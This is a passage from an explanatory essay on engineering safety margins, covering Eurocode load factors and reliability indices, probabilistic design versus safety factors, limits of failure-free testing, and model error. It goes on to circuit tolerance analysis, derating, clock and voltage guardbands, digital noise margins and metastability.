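4. The part passes if its design strength is at least the design load, which requires an average strength 1.82 times the average load. Its β is then 3.9, slightly above the target because the chosen values of α are a little cautious.

If V were 0.05 for both, the same target would require an average strength only 1.34 times the average load.

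The Eurocode factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, such as the weight of the structure, and 1.50 for variable loads, such as wind, snow and furniture. If a structure carries 10 kN of each, the design load is 28.5 kN. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists material factors of 1.0 for steel and 1.5 for masonry, so steel needs a characteristic strength of 28.5 kN for this load and masonry needs 42.75 kN. A factor of 1.0 adds no margin, but part of steel's reserve is already in its characteristic strength. By the paper's figures, only about 1 piece of steel in 10,000 is weaker than this value, compared with 1 piece of masonry in 20.

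These few factors are used for very different structures, and the resulting reliability varies. Köhler and colleagues calculated β for 810 design situations with various materials and loads. The average was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48, depending on which of three permitted formulas a country uses to combine loads. With the formula that gave the highest average, individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, or failure probabilities from 1 in 120 to 1 in 290,000. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* reports averages generally above the target, but with a large scatter that leaves a non-negligible share of designs below it. Both studies found scatter, but the average evidently depends on what researchers assume about loads and materials.

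Köhler and colleagues looked for factors that would bring every situation closer to the target. They arrived at 1.19 for permanent loads, 1.60 for people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow, which reduced the standard deviation of β from 0.46 to 0.24. The second generation of the Eurocodes still keeps 1.35 and 1.50. Formichi quotes three reasons for caution about so large a change: the theoretical basis is open to question, the existing factors have no record of poor performance that calls for urgent change, and the economic consequences could be far-reaching. Köhler and colleagues also know of no evidence of higher failure rates in about 20 years of use. If common designs really had a 1 in 120 chance of failing within 50 years, engineers would probably have noticed by now. The designs with that calculated chance may be rare, or the assumed distributions may be too pessimistic.

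### The case for probabilities, and the replies

Freudenthal (1962), in *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, argued that the probability of failure is the only rational measure of safety. If load and strength vary, so does the ratio between them. A safety factor of 1.5 is then only a typical value from a distribution of possible ratios, and has no engineering significance beyond that. The probability of failure accounts for the entire distribution. It also accounts for time, because a structure that is safe enough for 10 years may not be safe enough for 100. Engineers can also use it to compare structures with and without spare load paths, which a safety factor of 1.5 on every part does not distinguish.

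The table of hypothetical parts supports Freudenthal, since anyone who knows the distributions can calculate the risk and doesn't need the safety factor. But engineers seldom know the distributions well enough. Failures come from the tails, where loads are unusually high and strengths unusually low, and there are few measurements there.

The distribution assumed for the load can greatly change the calculated probability of failure. The part with standard deviations of 7.5 and 5 has a 1 in 69 million chance of failing if its load is normally distributed. If the load instead has a Gumbel distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, the chance is about 1 in 100,000, some 660 times higher. Köhler and colleagues use the Gumbel distribution for extremes of wind and snow. Most of these failures involve loads near 136. If each load is the highest of its year, one that high occurs about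 once in 16,000 years. Engineers may have good reasons to prefer a Gumbel distribution, and a few decades of data can help them choose, but no weather record is long enough to check the curve at 136.

Vrouwenvelder largely concedes this. There is usually too little information to treat the calculated probability as a frequency, so reliability specialists treat it as a degree of belief, which they can update as they learn more. β is therefore more useful for comparisons than for forecasts, and a value of 3.8 does not mean that 7 buildings in 100,000 will collapse. If a timber roof has a β of 2.8 and a concrete floor has 4.2 under similar assumptions, it probably makes sense to move some money from the floor to the roof, even if both figures are somewhat wrong.

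A different objection is that some dangers have no meaningful probability, so a calculated failure probability of 1 in 14,000 doesn't include them. JCSS's targets leave out failures due to human error or ignorance, and Formichi quotes a note in the Eurocode that it "does not make allowance for gross human errors". Vrouwenvelder adds deliberate attacks, in which someone tries to apply a load greater than the strength, and hazards that engineers have overlooked.

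For such cases the Eurocodes rely on both quality checks and robustness, the ability of a structure to survive an unforeseen event without damage out of proportion to the cause. Formichi illustrates this with Ronan Point, a London tower block where a gas explosion in one flat brought down a corner of the building in 1968.

Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that safety factors and probabilistic analysis complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and for judging what a safety measure achieves, but in most applications it cannot give an objective probability of failure. They consider safety factors indispensable for dangers that cannot be given a meaningful probability. That seems right when the danger is more load or less strength than expected. But if a runaway lorry destroys a column,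 a second path for the load helps the building more than a 50 per cent reserve in every beam.

The philosophers Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, explain why safety factors might be reasonable even if probabilities are the better measure in principle. They compare a safety factor to the rule that a driver should stay three seconds behind the car in front. Nobody thinks three seconds is exactly the best gap. Standard decision theory would have the driver weigh every possible outcome by its probability and value, but a driver who tried to do this on the motorway would be more dangerous than one who followed the rule. The theory can still be correct as a criterion of rightness, a standard for judging whether an action was the best one. The three-second rule is only a decision method, a practical way to make a good enough choice with limited time and information.

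On this view, a safety factor reflects both knowledge about loads and materials and a judgement about how much safety is enough. People may have adjusted it over decades in response to accidents and then forgotten the details. The decision to keep the factors of 1.35 and 1.50, partly because nothing had gone badly wrong, fits this description well.

Clausen and Cantwell do not think this makes factors trustworthy in general. They give a fictional example from toxicology, where a common rule is to divide a dose that does not harm rats by ten to get a safe dose for humans. If the harmless dose for rats is 4 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, the rule gives 0.4 for humans. But according to a statistical analysis of the same data, the highest harmless dose for humans could be anywhere between about 0.15 and 33, so the data do not rule out harm at 0.4. Anyone who relies on the rule takes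 what Clausen and Cantwell call an epistemic risk, meaning that they do not know how large a danger they are accepting.

Some of the dispute disappears in modern building codes, where designers apply partial factors that code writers have tuned using probabilities. The remaining disagreement is about how far to trust the probabilities, particularly very small ones.

### What failure-free tests can establish

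An engineer who distrusts the calculation might test the product and count failures, but a very reliable product will probably not fail during an ordinary test. A test without failures still sets an upper limit on the failure rate.

If devices fail at a constant rate λ, the chance that a test of n device-hours produces no failures is e^(−λn). This chance is 5 per cent when λ is about 3/n, because e^(−3) is about 0.05. At any higher rate, the chance would be below 5 per cent, so 3/n is the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the failure rate. After 3,000 device-hours without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one per 1,000 device-hours.

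To claim a failure rate below one per billion hours (1 FIT), the test must run for 3 billion device-hours, or about 340,000 device-years, without a failure. With 10,000 devices, it would take 34 years. If one device failed, the bound would rise to 4.7/n, where n is the number of device-hours, and the test would need to be more than 50% longer.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a typical aircraft-control requirement of a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a ten-hour flight. That corresponds to an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Testers should expect to wait 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single system, or 114 years with 10,000 systems. Fault-tolerant control systems are so expensive that testers can seldom afford more than ten.

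They also consider whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the rate at which a program improves as programmers remove its faults. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six fixes. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft requirement after 23 fixes, but testers would have to run it for about 340,000 years to find the last of those faults.

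Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion about complex software in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) found that requirements had become harder to verify. The protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station needed a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10 million each time it was needed, while the figure for a newer British reactor design was 1 in a billion. Faster computers had made it possible to simulate far more tests, but the results were weak evidence unless the simulator was accurate and the program that marked the answers was correct.

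Littlewood and Strigini think that engineers should state each claim together with the confidence that the evidence supports. They do not propose a fixed limit on what people can verify. Some safety experts they respect oppose using probabilities for design faults at all, because they think it encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that an honest calculation may show little reason for confidence before a system enters service, which is useful to know.

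Ordinary use eventually provides more evidence than any test. An operator with 100,000 identical chips accumulates 876 million device-hours in a year, and if none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3.4 failures per billion hours. But by then people have relied on the chips for a year, and the result applies only to the same design in similar conditions. Anyone who wants to claim one in a billion before the chips are in use has to rely mostly on theory.

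### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A theoretical estimate depends on the model premise, that the theory and calculations are correct. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is only the probability of failure if the argument behind it is sound. Write X for failure and A for a sound argument. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

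Suppose an engineer calculates that a product has a 1 in a billion chance of failing. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 such calculations contains a serious mistake, and that when one does, the product has a 1 in 100 chance of failing. The chance that the calculation is mistaken and the product fails is then 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000. The calculated risk adds almost nothing to this, so the real risk is about 10,000 times the calculated one. If the product does fail, a mistake in the calculation is almost certainly the reason.

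Model error matters most for products with the lowest calculated risk. The same possibility of error makes little difference to the estimate for an ordinary building, where adding 1 in 100,000 to a calculated risk of 7 in 100,000 gives 8 in 100,000.

Ord and colleagues say a mistake can enter through the background theory, the model that applies it to the case, or the arithmetic. For the shelf, these would be the theory of bending, the assumption that both supports stay put, and the calculation that gave a stress of 8.2 MPa. An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is not obviously pessimistic. They cite hospital studies in which staff got the dose wrong in 1 to 2 per cent of cases, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found about 11 per cent of the statistical results flawed. Most of those flaws were small, though, and safety engineers have more time to check their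 work. The true rate of serious errors in safety calculations is unknown.

The chance of failure after a mistake is even harder to estimate. *Probing the Improbable* uses 1 in 1,000 in its example, which gives a total risk of 1 in a million. But a faulty argument can still have a true conclusion. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay that collects cases from mathematics, finds that many published proofs contain errors but their theorems usually turn out to be true. Likewise, an engineer might miscalculate the strength of a bridge that is strong enough anyway. Yet even if only 1 mistaken calculation in 10,000 led to a failure, the total risk would be 1 in 10 million, still 100 times the calculated risk.

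Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that an unknown error could just as well make the product safer than calculated. If the calculated risk is 1 in a billion, the true risk could be much higher, but it can be lower by at most 1 in a billion.

A larger margin helps if the engineer has misjudged the size of something, such as the load. The part with a factor of 1.5 has a calculated risk of failure of 1 in 69 million. If the engineer has underestimated the load by a sixth, so that it really averages 120 with a standard deviation of 6, the risk is about 1 in 1,100. With an average strength of 200 and the same relative scatter, the risk under the heavier load would be less than 1 in 100 billion.

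Extra strength does much less against a mistake about how the part fails. The strut that buckled on the first shuttle flight met a pressure wave at a frequency nobody had predicted. Thicker metal might have saved it, but would also have changed the structure's vibration frequency, possibly for the worse. Suppose extra strength cannot correct half of the dangerous mistakes. Then adding metal can at best halve the risk from model error, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 200,000. The calculated risk may meanwhile drop from 1 in a billion to 1 in a trillion, greatly overstating how much safer the product has become.

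A second, independent argument can reduce the risk more. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong only 1 time in a million. If the chance of failure when both are wrong is still 1 in 100, the risk from model error is 1 in 100 million. This is a good reason to load a real wing until it breaks as well as calculating its strength, because how the wing behaves in the test doesn't depend on the engineer's equations. But the two arguments are seldom fully independent. Engineers choose the test loads from predictions of what the aircraft will meet, and if those predictions are too low, the wing can pass both the calculation and the test and still break in flight.

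## Tolerances, derating and clock speed in electronic circuits

The behaviour of an electronic circuit can depend on hundreds of uncertain quantities, while the strength of a metal strap depends on a few. Every resistor, capacitor and transistor in the circuit differs slightly from its nominal value. A part's tolerance is its permitted deviation from that value. For example, a 1,000-ohm resistor with a 1 per cent tolerance may have a resistance anywhere from 990 to 1,010 ohms.

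The Reliability Analysis Center's *Worst Case Circuit Analysis Application Guidelines* (1993), written for the US military, describes a hypothetical company that reuses an old voltage regulator design without working out how component tolerances will affect it. Only 80 per cent of the regulators meet a new speed requirement, because one capacitor has too wide a tolerance. The company discovers the problem after customers have started using the regulators.

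### Three ways to combine tolerances

A voltage divider is a pair of resistors in series that turns a higher voltage into a lower one. The output is the input multiplied by R2 / (R1 + R2), so two equal resistors turn 10 volts into 5. If both have a tolerance of 1 per cent, engineers can estimate the output error in three ways.

*Extreme value analysis* sets every part to the tolerance limit that gives the worst result. The output is highest when R2 is 1 per cent too high and R1 is 1 per cent too low. It is then 10 × 1.01 / (0.99 + 1.01), or 5.05 volts, 1 per cent above the nominal 5 volts. Swapping the deviations gives the lowest output, 4.95 volts.

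*Root-sum-square analysis* takes into account that the two resistors are unlikely to be at opposite limits. A 1 per cent deviation in one resistor alone changes the output by about 0.5 per cent. The analyst squares the two effects, adds them and takes the square root, which gives √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.7 per cent. The estimated output range is 4.965 to 5.035 volts.

In a *Monte Carlo simulation*, a computer models thousands of dividers. It draws each resistance at random from an assumed distribution, calculates the output and counts how many dividers meet the requirement. System Reliability Center's *Worst Case Circuit Analysis (WCCA)* gives 1,000 to 50,000 runs as typical. The ECSS handbook calls for 95 per cent confidence that at least 99.5 per cent of circuits will work. By the reasoning for failure-free tests, 598 runs without a failure would show this. By the handbook's formula,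 estimating the whole distribution of outputs to within one percentage point takes about 18,500 runs.

The results of the first two methods differ more as the number of parts grows. Suppose a signal passes through a chain of logic gates (the small circuits that make up a chip), and each gate takes 10 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second), give or take 1 ps.

| Gates in the chain | Nominal delay | Extreme value | Root-sum-square |
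|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 ps | ± 4 ps | ± 2 ps |
| 25 | 250 ps | ± 25 ps | ± 5 ps |
| 100 | 1,000 ps | ± 100 ps | ± 10 ps |

If n components contribute equal errors, the worst-case total is n times a single error, while the root-sum-square total is √n times a single error. For 100 gates, the worst-case estimate is ten times the root-sum-square estimate.

The smaller estimate is correct only if the deviations are independent. Gates on the same chip went through the same manufacturing steps, so if one is slow, the others probably are too. If all 100 gates are slow for the same reason, the error is the full 100 ps. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of gates, the root-sum-square estimate rises from 10 ps to 71 ps. In other circuits, a shared cause can reduce the error. If both resistors in the divider warm up together and gain 1 per cent, the output doesn't change.

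Analysts separate random deviations from biases, whose direction is known. They add biases directly and use root-sum-square only for the random deviations. System Reliability Center works through an example for a 1,200-microfarad capacitor in a spacecraft. The initial tolerance of 20 per cent, marked on the label, and ageing of 10 per cent are random, and combine to 22.4 per cent. Cold can lower the capacitance by 28 per cent and vacuum by another 20, so with the random part added, the lowest value is 70.4 per cent below nominal. Heat and radiation can raise it by 17 and 12 per cent, which puts the highest value 51.4 per cent above nominal.

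Root-sum-square analysis also usually treats a tolerance as three standard deviations of a normal distribution. On that assumption, 99.7 per cent of the dividers are within 0.7 per cent of the right voltage. But if the resistances are spread evenly between the two limits, about 8.6 per cent of the dividers are outside that range.

### When the corners are not the worst case

Extreme value analysis relies on the circuit being monotonic, meaning that raising a given parameter always moves the result in the same direction.

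Heating in a temperature sensor is a simple exception, because it can peak between the extremes of the sensor's resistance. Suppose the resistance varies from 200 ohms when hot to 5,000 ohms when cold, and a 10-volt supply feeds the sensor through a fixed 1,000-ohm resistor. The power that heats the sensor is 10² × R / (1,000 + R)², where R is the sensor's resistance. This is 13.9 milliwatts at both 200 and 5,000 ohms, but 25 milliwatts at 1,000 ohms. A sensor that can withstand only 20 milliwatts would therefore pass a check at both ends of the range but overheat in the middle.

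The Reliability Analysis Center warned in 1993 that most circuit simulators could not detect when the worst case fell inside a parameter's range rather than at its limits, so their worst-case feature could give wrong results. Designers have to search inside the range as well. That is easy for one parameter, but trying every combination of ten values for each of 20 parameters would take 10²⁰ calculations, so designers have to use their understanding of the circuit to decide where to look.

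Even a perfect search covers only the ranges the analyst chose. Many "worst-case" analyses cover only the conditions that engineers consider credible. Engineers analysing electronic equipment commonly assume that the power supply and the surroundings stay within specification. If a faulty supply delivers twice its normal voltage, the analysis no longer applies. It may be reasonable to leave out such a fault, but that depends on how likely it is, and a manager who reads the report may not realise that someone has already made that judgement.

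### Derating

A circuit can produce the right output while slowly destroying one of its parts. Designers therefore also calculate the stress on each part and keep it well below the manufacturer's rating. This practice, called derating, is roughly equivalent to applying a safety factor to a strap.

European space projects follow ECSS's *Derating* (2021), which sets limits for each family of parts. These are a few of them:

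| Part | Quantity | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Metal-film precision resistor | Voltage | 80% of rating |
| Metal-film precision resistor | Power | 50% of rating up to 125 °C, falling to zero at 150 °C |
| Field-effect transistor | Voltage from drain to source | 80% of rating, or less if radiation requires it |
| Field-effect transistor | Current | 75% of rating |
| Logic chip | Output current | 80% of rating |
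| Logic chip | Internal temperature | 110 °C, or 40 °C below the rated maximum if that is lower |

The temperature limit for logic chips can rise to 125 °C if the manufacturer has suitable test evidence and the rated maximum is high enough. Bundled wires also need derating because they heat one another. In a bundle of ten, each wire may carry 57 per cent of the current allowed for a single wire, and in a bundle of 300, only 12 per cent.

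A part's derated limit applies to its worst-case stress. In a sample circuit from the Reliability Analysis Center, one resistor is rated at 10 watts and derated to 9. When the supply voltage is at its highest and the resistance at its lowest, the resistor must dissipate 11.4 watts, which exceeds even its full rating. The designer needs a resistor with a higher power rating or a different circuit.

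Derating can also absorb a modest mistake in the calculation. The same guidelines describe a 10-ohm resistor that receives 5 volts half of the time. It dissipates 2.5 watts during that time, so its average power is 1.25 watts. An engineer who averages the current first gets 0.25 amps and calculates a power of only 0.625 watts. If the engineer then followed the 50 per cent rule and chose a resistor rated at 1.25 watts, the mistake would use up the entire reserve, but the resistor would still be within its rating.

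ECSS forbids using derating to justify a higher quality grade for a part, and applies its derating limits only to parts that have already passed rigorous tests. *NASA-STD-8739.11 Tutorial Overview* (Majewicz, 2025) describes NASA's newer parts standard, which also treats selection, testing and derating together, at four levels of assurance. ECSS also warns against derating too much, because it makes equipment larger, heavier and more expensive.

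The supply voltage of a logic chip is an exception. ECSS allows the full maximum voltage recommended by the manufacturer. Lowering the voltage would make the transistors switch more slowly, and the chip might not finish its calculations in time. Engineers can reduce the clock speed instead. A table from NAVSEA (2014), the US Navy's command for ship systems, limits hermetically sealed digital chips to 90 per cent of their rated frequency.

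### How fast a chip can run

A chip's clock ticks billions of times a second. At each tick, registers (rows of storage cells) store the values at their inputs. Between ticks, logic gates use the stored values to calculate the next ones. Even if every gate gives the right answer despite electrical noise, the answer has to arrive before the next tick. The time between ticks must cover four things:

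1. *Register delay.* After a tick, the first register takes a moment to put its new value on its output.
2. *Logic delay.* The signal has to travel through gates and wires to the next register.
3. *Setup time.* The value must be steady for a short time before the next tick, or the register may store the wrong one.
4. *Clock uncertainty.* The tick may reach the second register early, because the clock is slightly irregular and its signal does not arrive everywhere at once.

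The shortest safe clock period is the sum of these four times, and the highest safe frequency is 1 divided by that period. A chip has a huge number of paths between registers, and the slowest path on each clock limits that clock's frequency.

Circuit delays depend on process, voltage and temperature. Process variation in manufacturing makes transistors faster on some chips than on others. Voltage varies because the supply sags when many transistors switch at once. A corner is a combination of extreme values of all three. The slow corner usually has slow transistors, low voltage and high temperature. But at low supply voltages, transistors can become slower in the cold, so designers check cold corners as well.

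Suppose the slowest path typically has a register delay of 40 ps, a logic delay of 290 ps and a setup time of 30 ps. These figures are illustrative. The total is 360 ps, which corresponds to 2.8 GHz (billion ticks per second). The designer then adds the margins:

1. At the slow corner everything takes 25 per cent longer, so the path needs 450 ps.
2. Transistors slow down with age. An allowance of 5 per cent brings the total to 472.5 ps.
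3. Clock uncertainty adds 30 ps, for a total of about 502 ps.

The safe frequency is 2.0 GHz. A new, typical chip in typical conditions could run at about 2.6 GHz with the same 30 ps allowance for an irregular clock. Allowing for the slow corner and ageing therefore lowers this chip's rated speed by 22 per cent. Manufacturers can recover some of that by testing each chip and selling the fast ones with a higher speed rating. The test replaces a pessimistic assumption about manufacturing with a measurement, but the manufacturer still doesn't know the buyer's cooling, power supply or years of use.

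A signal can also arrive too early. A new value that takes a short path may overwrite the old one before the next register has safely stored it. To prevent this, the register delay and logic delay must together exceed the time the old value must remain, plus any difference in when the clock tick reaches the two registers. This is hardest at the fast corner, where the transistors are quick and the voltage is high. Slowing the clock does not help because the condition does not depend on the clock period, so a chip checked only at the slow corner could fail at every clock speed.

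### Measured guardbands

Instead of slowing the clock, a manufacturer can supply more voltage than most chips need. This extra voltage, called a guardband, significantly increases power consumption because the power a chip uses for switching rises with the square of the voltage.

Researchers measure the guardband by lowering the voltage at a fixed clock speed until programs stop running correctly. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (Papadimitriou, Chatzidimitriou and colleagues, 2020) collects results for many processors and for graphics processing units (GPUs), which also run most AI models.

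| Hardware | Possible voltage reduction | Power saved |
|---|---|---|
| IBM POWER7 processor | 5.8 to 7% | 13.8% on average |
| X-Gene 2 server processor | 6.1 to 11.7% | 11.6 to 18.4% |
| Intel Haswell processor | 10 to 10.6% | 17 to 20% |
| Intel Sandy Bridge-E processor | 12.1 to 15% | 12 to 20% |
| Nvidia Kepler GPUs | 9.2 to 18.3% | 8 to 25% |
| Nvidia Fermi GPUs | 11.6 to 20.3% | 7 to 22% |

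These chips are at least about a decade old, and the percentages may differ for current ones. Memory can also have a large guardband. *Understanding Power Consumption and Reliability of High-Bandwidth Memory with Voltage Underscaling* (2021) reported a guardband of 19 per cent in *high-bandwidth memory*, which manufacturers place next to the processor in AI chips. Removing the guardband cut power use by a factor of 1.5. Lowering the voltage further saved more power but flipped some stored bits.

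One study of the GPUs that Papadimitriou and colleagues survey broke the guardband down by cause. Manufacturing variation accounted for about 0.07 volts and temperature for 0.02. The largest share, about 0.1 volts, covered the brief voltage drops that occur when a chip's activity changes suddenly. The size of these drops depends on the program, so the amount of unused guardband also varies by program.

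The X-Gene 2 results show how hard it is to find the worst case by experiment. The researchers ran ten programs, one core at a time, on a typical chip, a fast one and a slow one. The normal voltage was 980 millivolts, but the most demanding program needed only 885 on the typical and fast chips and 900 on the slow one. When they ran programs on all the cores at once, the choice of program hardly mattered, and the number and arrangement of busy cores mattered more. Measurements on the newer X-Gene 3 suggested why, since every program caused voltage drops of 55 to 65 millivolts when all 32 cores were active. Testing one core at a time would have missed the effect of running many cores together, which mattered most.

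Some of the measured gap is needed as a safety margin. A test of a few chips is unlikely to include the weakest of a million, ageing will use up part of the gap later, and the test programs may miss rare errors. An operator who lowers the voltage to the measured minimum leaves no known margin. Still, these results make it likely that most chips use noticeably more power than they need for most of their lives.

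### Detecting errors instead of preventing them

A chip that can detect late signals could use a smaller guardband. Researchers at the University of Michigan published an influential design of this kind, called Razor, in 2003. On critical paths, Razor adds a second storage cell that samples the same signal slightly later than the main register. If the two samples differ, the main register sampled too soon, so the chip uses the later sample and repeats the affected work.

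Suppose the chip with the safe period of 502 ps runs at 400 ps instead, which makes its clock about 25 per cent faster, and its extra cells sample 102 ps after the main registers. If one tick in 1,000 causes an error and each correction takes ten ticks, corrections slow the chip by only 1 per cent. The same scheme can save energy if the operator keeps the speed constant and lowers the voltage until errors appear.

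Razor still depends on a worst-case calculation. If a signal takes longer than 502 ps, both samples may be wrong in the same way, and the chip will not detect the error. Razor also requires designers to add delay to short paths, because a new value that arrives within 102 ps of the tick will reach the second cell too soon and cause a false alarm. Paths without a second cell still need their full margin.

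Later researchers have tried methods that need less new hardware. Papadimitriou and colleagues describe a system that predicts the minimum voltage for each GPU program from counts of the chip's activity. The system saved about 20 per cent of the energy. Its predictions were within 3 per cent for the programs used to train it but could be further off for unfamiliar ones, so the researchers added a fallback in which the computer's main processor recovers from GPU errors.

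In *Evaluating the effects of reducing voltage margins for energy-efficient operation of MPSoCs*, Cirilo do Nascimento, Georgiou and colleagues (2022) ran a commercial multicore chip below the manufacturer's guardband. This cut energy use by up to 27 per cent for the same performance. They plan eventually to use the chip's cores to detect and correct errors. However, checking every calculation on a second core would roughly double the work, which would use far more energy than the lower voltage saved. To save energy overall, the scheme needs either a check that uses less energy or cores that would otherwise sit idle but still draw power.

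Some programs may not need every error corrected. *Faults That Fortify* (2026) considers neural networks on GPUs at reduced voltage. The likelihood of a timing error rises exponentially as the margin shrinks, and most errors appear as small deviations in arithmetic. A neural network can sometimes tolerate these, but at still lower voltages the calculations become unstable and training degrades. The size of the errors matters as much as their number. In a simple adder, the leftmost digits are often the last to settle, and an error there changes the result far more than one on the right.

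## How imperfect parts can compute exact results

Some neural networks can tolerate a few wrong digits, but most programs need every bit (a single 0 or 1) to be right. If one bit of a bank balance flips, the error might be a penny or millions of pounds. The transistors that hold the balance all differ slightly from their design, and the voltages between them are never quite steady, yet engineers have built computers that produce exact results from these imperfect parts.

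### Why copies of a voltage get worse

Analogue circuits cannot compute exact results with imperfect parts, because every voltage represents a different value. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a circuit that processes a black-and-white picture, representing the brightness of each point by a voltage from 0 volts for black to 1 volt for white. Some blocks copy the voltage and others invert it, turning black into white. After an even number of inversions the picture should match the original, but it comes out blurred because every block adds a small error. Later blocks can't remove the error, since 0.503 volts could be 0.5 volts with an error or the correct voltage for a slightly lighter grey.

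The errors also add up. If each of 1,000 blocks in a chain is off by up to 1 millivolt, the total error could reach 1 volt, which is the whole range from black to white. If the errors are independent, the root-sum-square estimate is about 32 millivolts, but it still grows with the length of the chain.

### Four voltage thresholds

Each signal in a digital circuit has only two possible values. One range of voltages represents 0 and another represents 1, so a small error in the voltage need not change the value.

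A single dividing line at 0.6 volts would not be enough, because a circuit can't quickly and cheaply distinguish 0.599 volts from 0.601. Designers therefore leave a gap between the two ranges, called the forbidden zone, where a gate may give any output at all. One problem remains. If a gate sends a 0 at a voltage just below the gap, a little noise on the wire can push it into the gap. The solution is to hold outputs to stricter limits than inputs, which takes four thresholds:

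| Threshold | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V_OL | Highest voltage a gate may send as a 0 | 0.2 V |
| V_IL | Highest voltage a gate must accept as a 0 | 0.4 V |
| V_IH | Lowest voltage a gate must accept as a 1 | 0.8 V |
| V_OH | Lowest voltage a gate may send as a 1 | 1.0 V |

The differences V_IL − V_OL and V_OH − V_IH are the noise margins, here 0.2 volts each. Suppose a gate sends a 0 at 0.15 volts and noise adds 0.2 volts. The next gate receives 0.35 volts, which it must still accept as a 0. If that gate is a copier, it removes the noise by sending out a fresh 0 at no more than 0.2 volts.

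The rule that valid inputs must lead to valid outputs is called the static discipline. A gate that follows it also needs a table of the correct output for every combination of inputs, and an upper limit on how long the output takes to settle. MIT OpenCourseWare shows that a network of such gates, of any size, also follows the static discipline if it contains no loops. The proof starts with the gates next to the inputs, which receive valid voltages and so send valid voltages to the next gates, and continues this way to the outputs.

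This is worst-case design applied to every wire. Noise on one wire doesn't reduce the margin on the next, whereas one problem can use up the reserve in an aircraft part.

Sources of the noise include voltage drops along wires, interference between neighbouring wires, differences between transistors, and heat. Much of it comes from the normal operation of the circuit, so designers can predict its size, but random noise has no firm upper limit. Suppose it is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 millivolts, which makes the margin ten standard deviations. In a chip where a billion gates each act a billion times a second, noise would exceed the margin about once every 36 hours. With a margin of twelve standard deviations, it would do so about once in 18 million years. Nobody can check whether noise follows a normal distribution that far from its average, so these figures are only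 a guide, but they show that a slightly wider margin can make such events far rarer.

### Why every gate needs gain

Gain is the change in a gate's output divided by the change in its input. In the example, the forbidden zone for inputs is 0.4 volts wide, from 0.4 to 0.8. Across it, the output must go from 0.2 volts or less to 1.0 volts or more, a change of at least 0.8 volts, so the gain must average at least 2. Outside the zone, the gain must mostly be well below 1, so that variations in the input shrink. A transistor circuit can behave like this, but a resistor network cannot. MIT's exercise set *The digital abstraction* includes devices whose gain never exceeds 1, and no choice of thresholds gives them any noise margin.

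One exercise describes a fictional device, made from a yeast cell, a speck of flour and a grain of salt, that multiplies two voltages, with its output limited to 2 volts. When both inputs carry the same voltage, it squares that voltage. Its gain is below 1 for inputs under half a volt and above 1 from there until the output reaches 2 volts. A chain of these devices turns 0.3 volts, a poor 0, into 0.09 volts and then 0.008 volts. It turns 1.7 volts, a poor 1, into 2 volts in a single step.

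Voltages near 1 volt take longer. An input of 1.01 volts becomes 1.02, 1.04, 1.08, 1.17, 1.37 and 1.89 before it reaches 2 volts at the seventh device. An input of 0.99 volts falls towards zero at a similar pace. An input of 1.0001 volts needs 13 devices to reach 2 volts, and an input of exactly 1 volt stays at 1 volt however long the chain is.

### Metastability

Real registers also have such a balance point. A register stores a bit in a loop of two inverters, each of which drives the other. The loop has two stable states, for 0 and 1, and a point in between where it can temporarily rest. A register at that point is metastable. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, compares it to a miniature-golf ball that stops on top of a hump. The slightest disturbance will send the ball down one side or the other, but nobody can predict which side or how soon.

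When registers share a clock, designers avoid metastability by making the clock slow enough for every signal to settle before a register samples it. They can't do this for signals that don't follow that clock, such as messages from a network or from a part of the chip with its own clock, because these can change just as a register samples them.

*Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) argues that no design can completely remove the problem. The title refers to an old puzzle about an ass that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Suppose the ass's position after an hour depends continuously on where it started. If it starts at either bale, it ends there, so some starting points must leave it stranded in between. Similarly, a register ends at 1 if its input changes early enough and at 0 if it changes late enough, so some timing in between must leave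 it undecided, whatever time limit the designer sets.

Adding a second circuit to detect when the register is undecided and pick a value doesn't solve the problem, because the second circuit also has to make a decision and can get stuck too. Random noise doesn't help either, because it is as likely to push a voltage towards the balance point as away from it. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter* (Branicky, 1993) gives a formal proof for circuits that meet certain continuity conditions. According to Lamport, engineers overlooked the problem for years because they did not believe that their circuits could produce a value halfway between 0 and 1.

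Fortunately, long hesitations are extremely rare. The expected time between failures follows from three steps:

1. A register becomes metastable only if its input changes within a short window, T_W, around a clock tick. If the clock ticks F_C times a second and the input changes F_D times a second, this happens T_W × F_C × F_D times a second.
2. The voltage then moves away from the balance point exponentially, growing by a factor of e (about 2.72) in each time constant, τ. The chance that the register is still undecided after a waiting time S is e^(−S/τ).
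3. The mean time between failures is therefore e^(S/τ) / (T_W × F_C × F_D).

Ginosar suggests a time constant of 10 ps and a window of 20 ps for one kind of chip. With a 1 GHz clock and 100 million input changes a second, the register becomes metastable two million times a second. The waiting time determines how often this does any harm:

| Waiting time | Mean time between failures |
|---|---|
| 200 ps | 4 minutes |
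| 300 ps | 62 days |
| 400 ps | 3,700 years |
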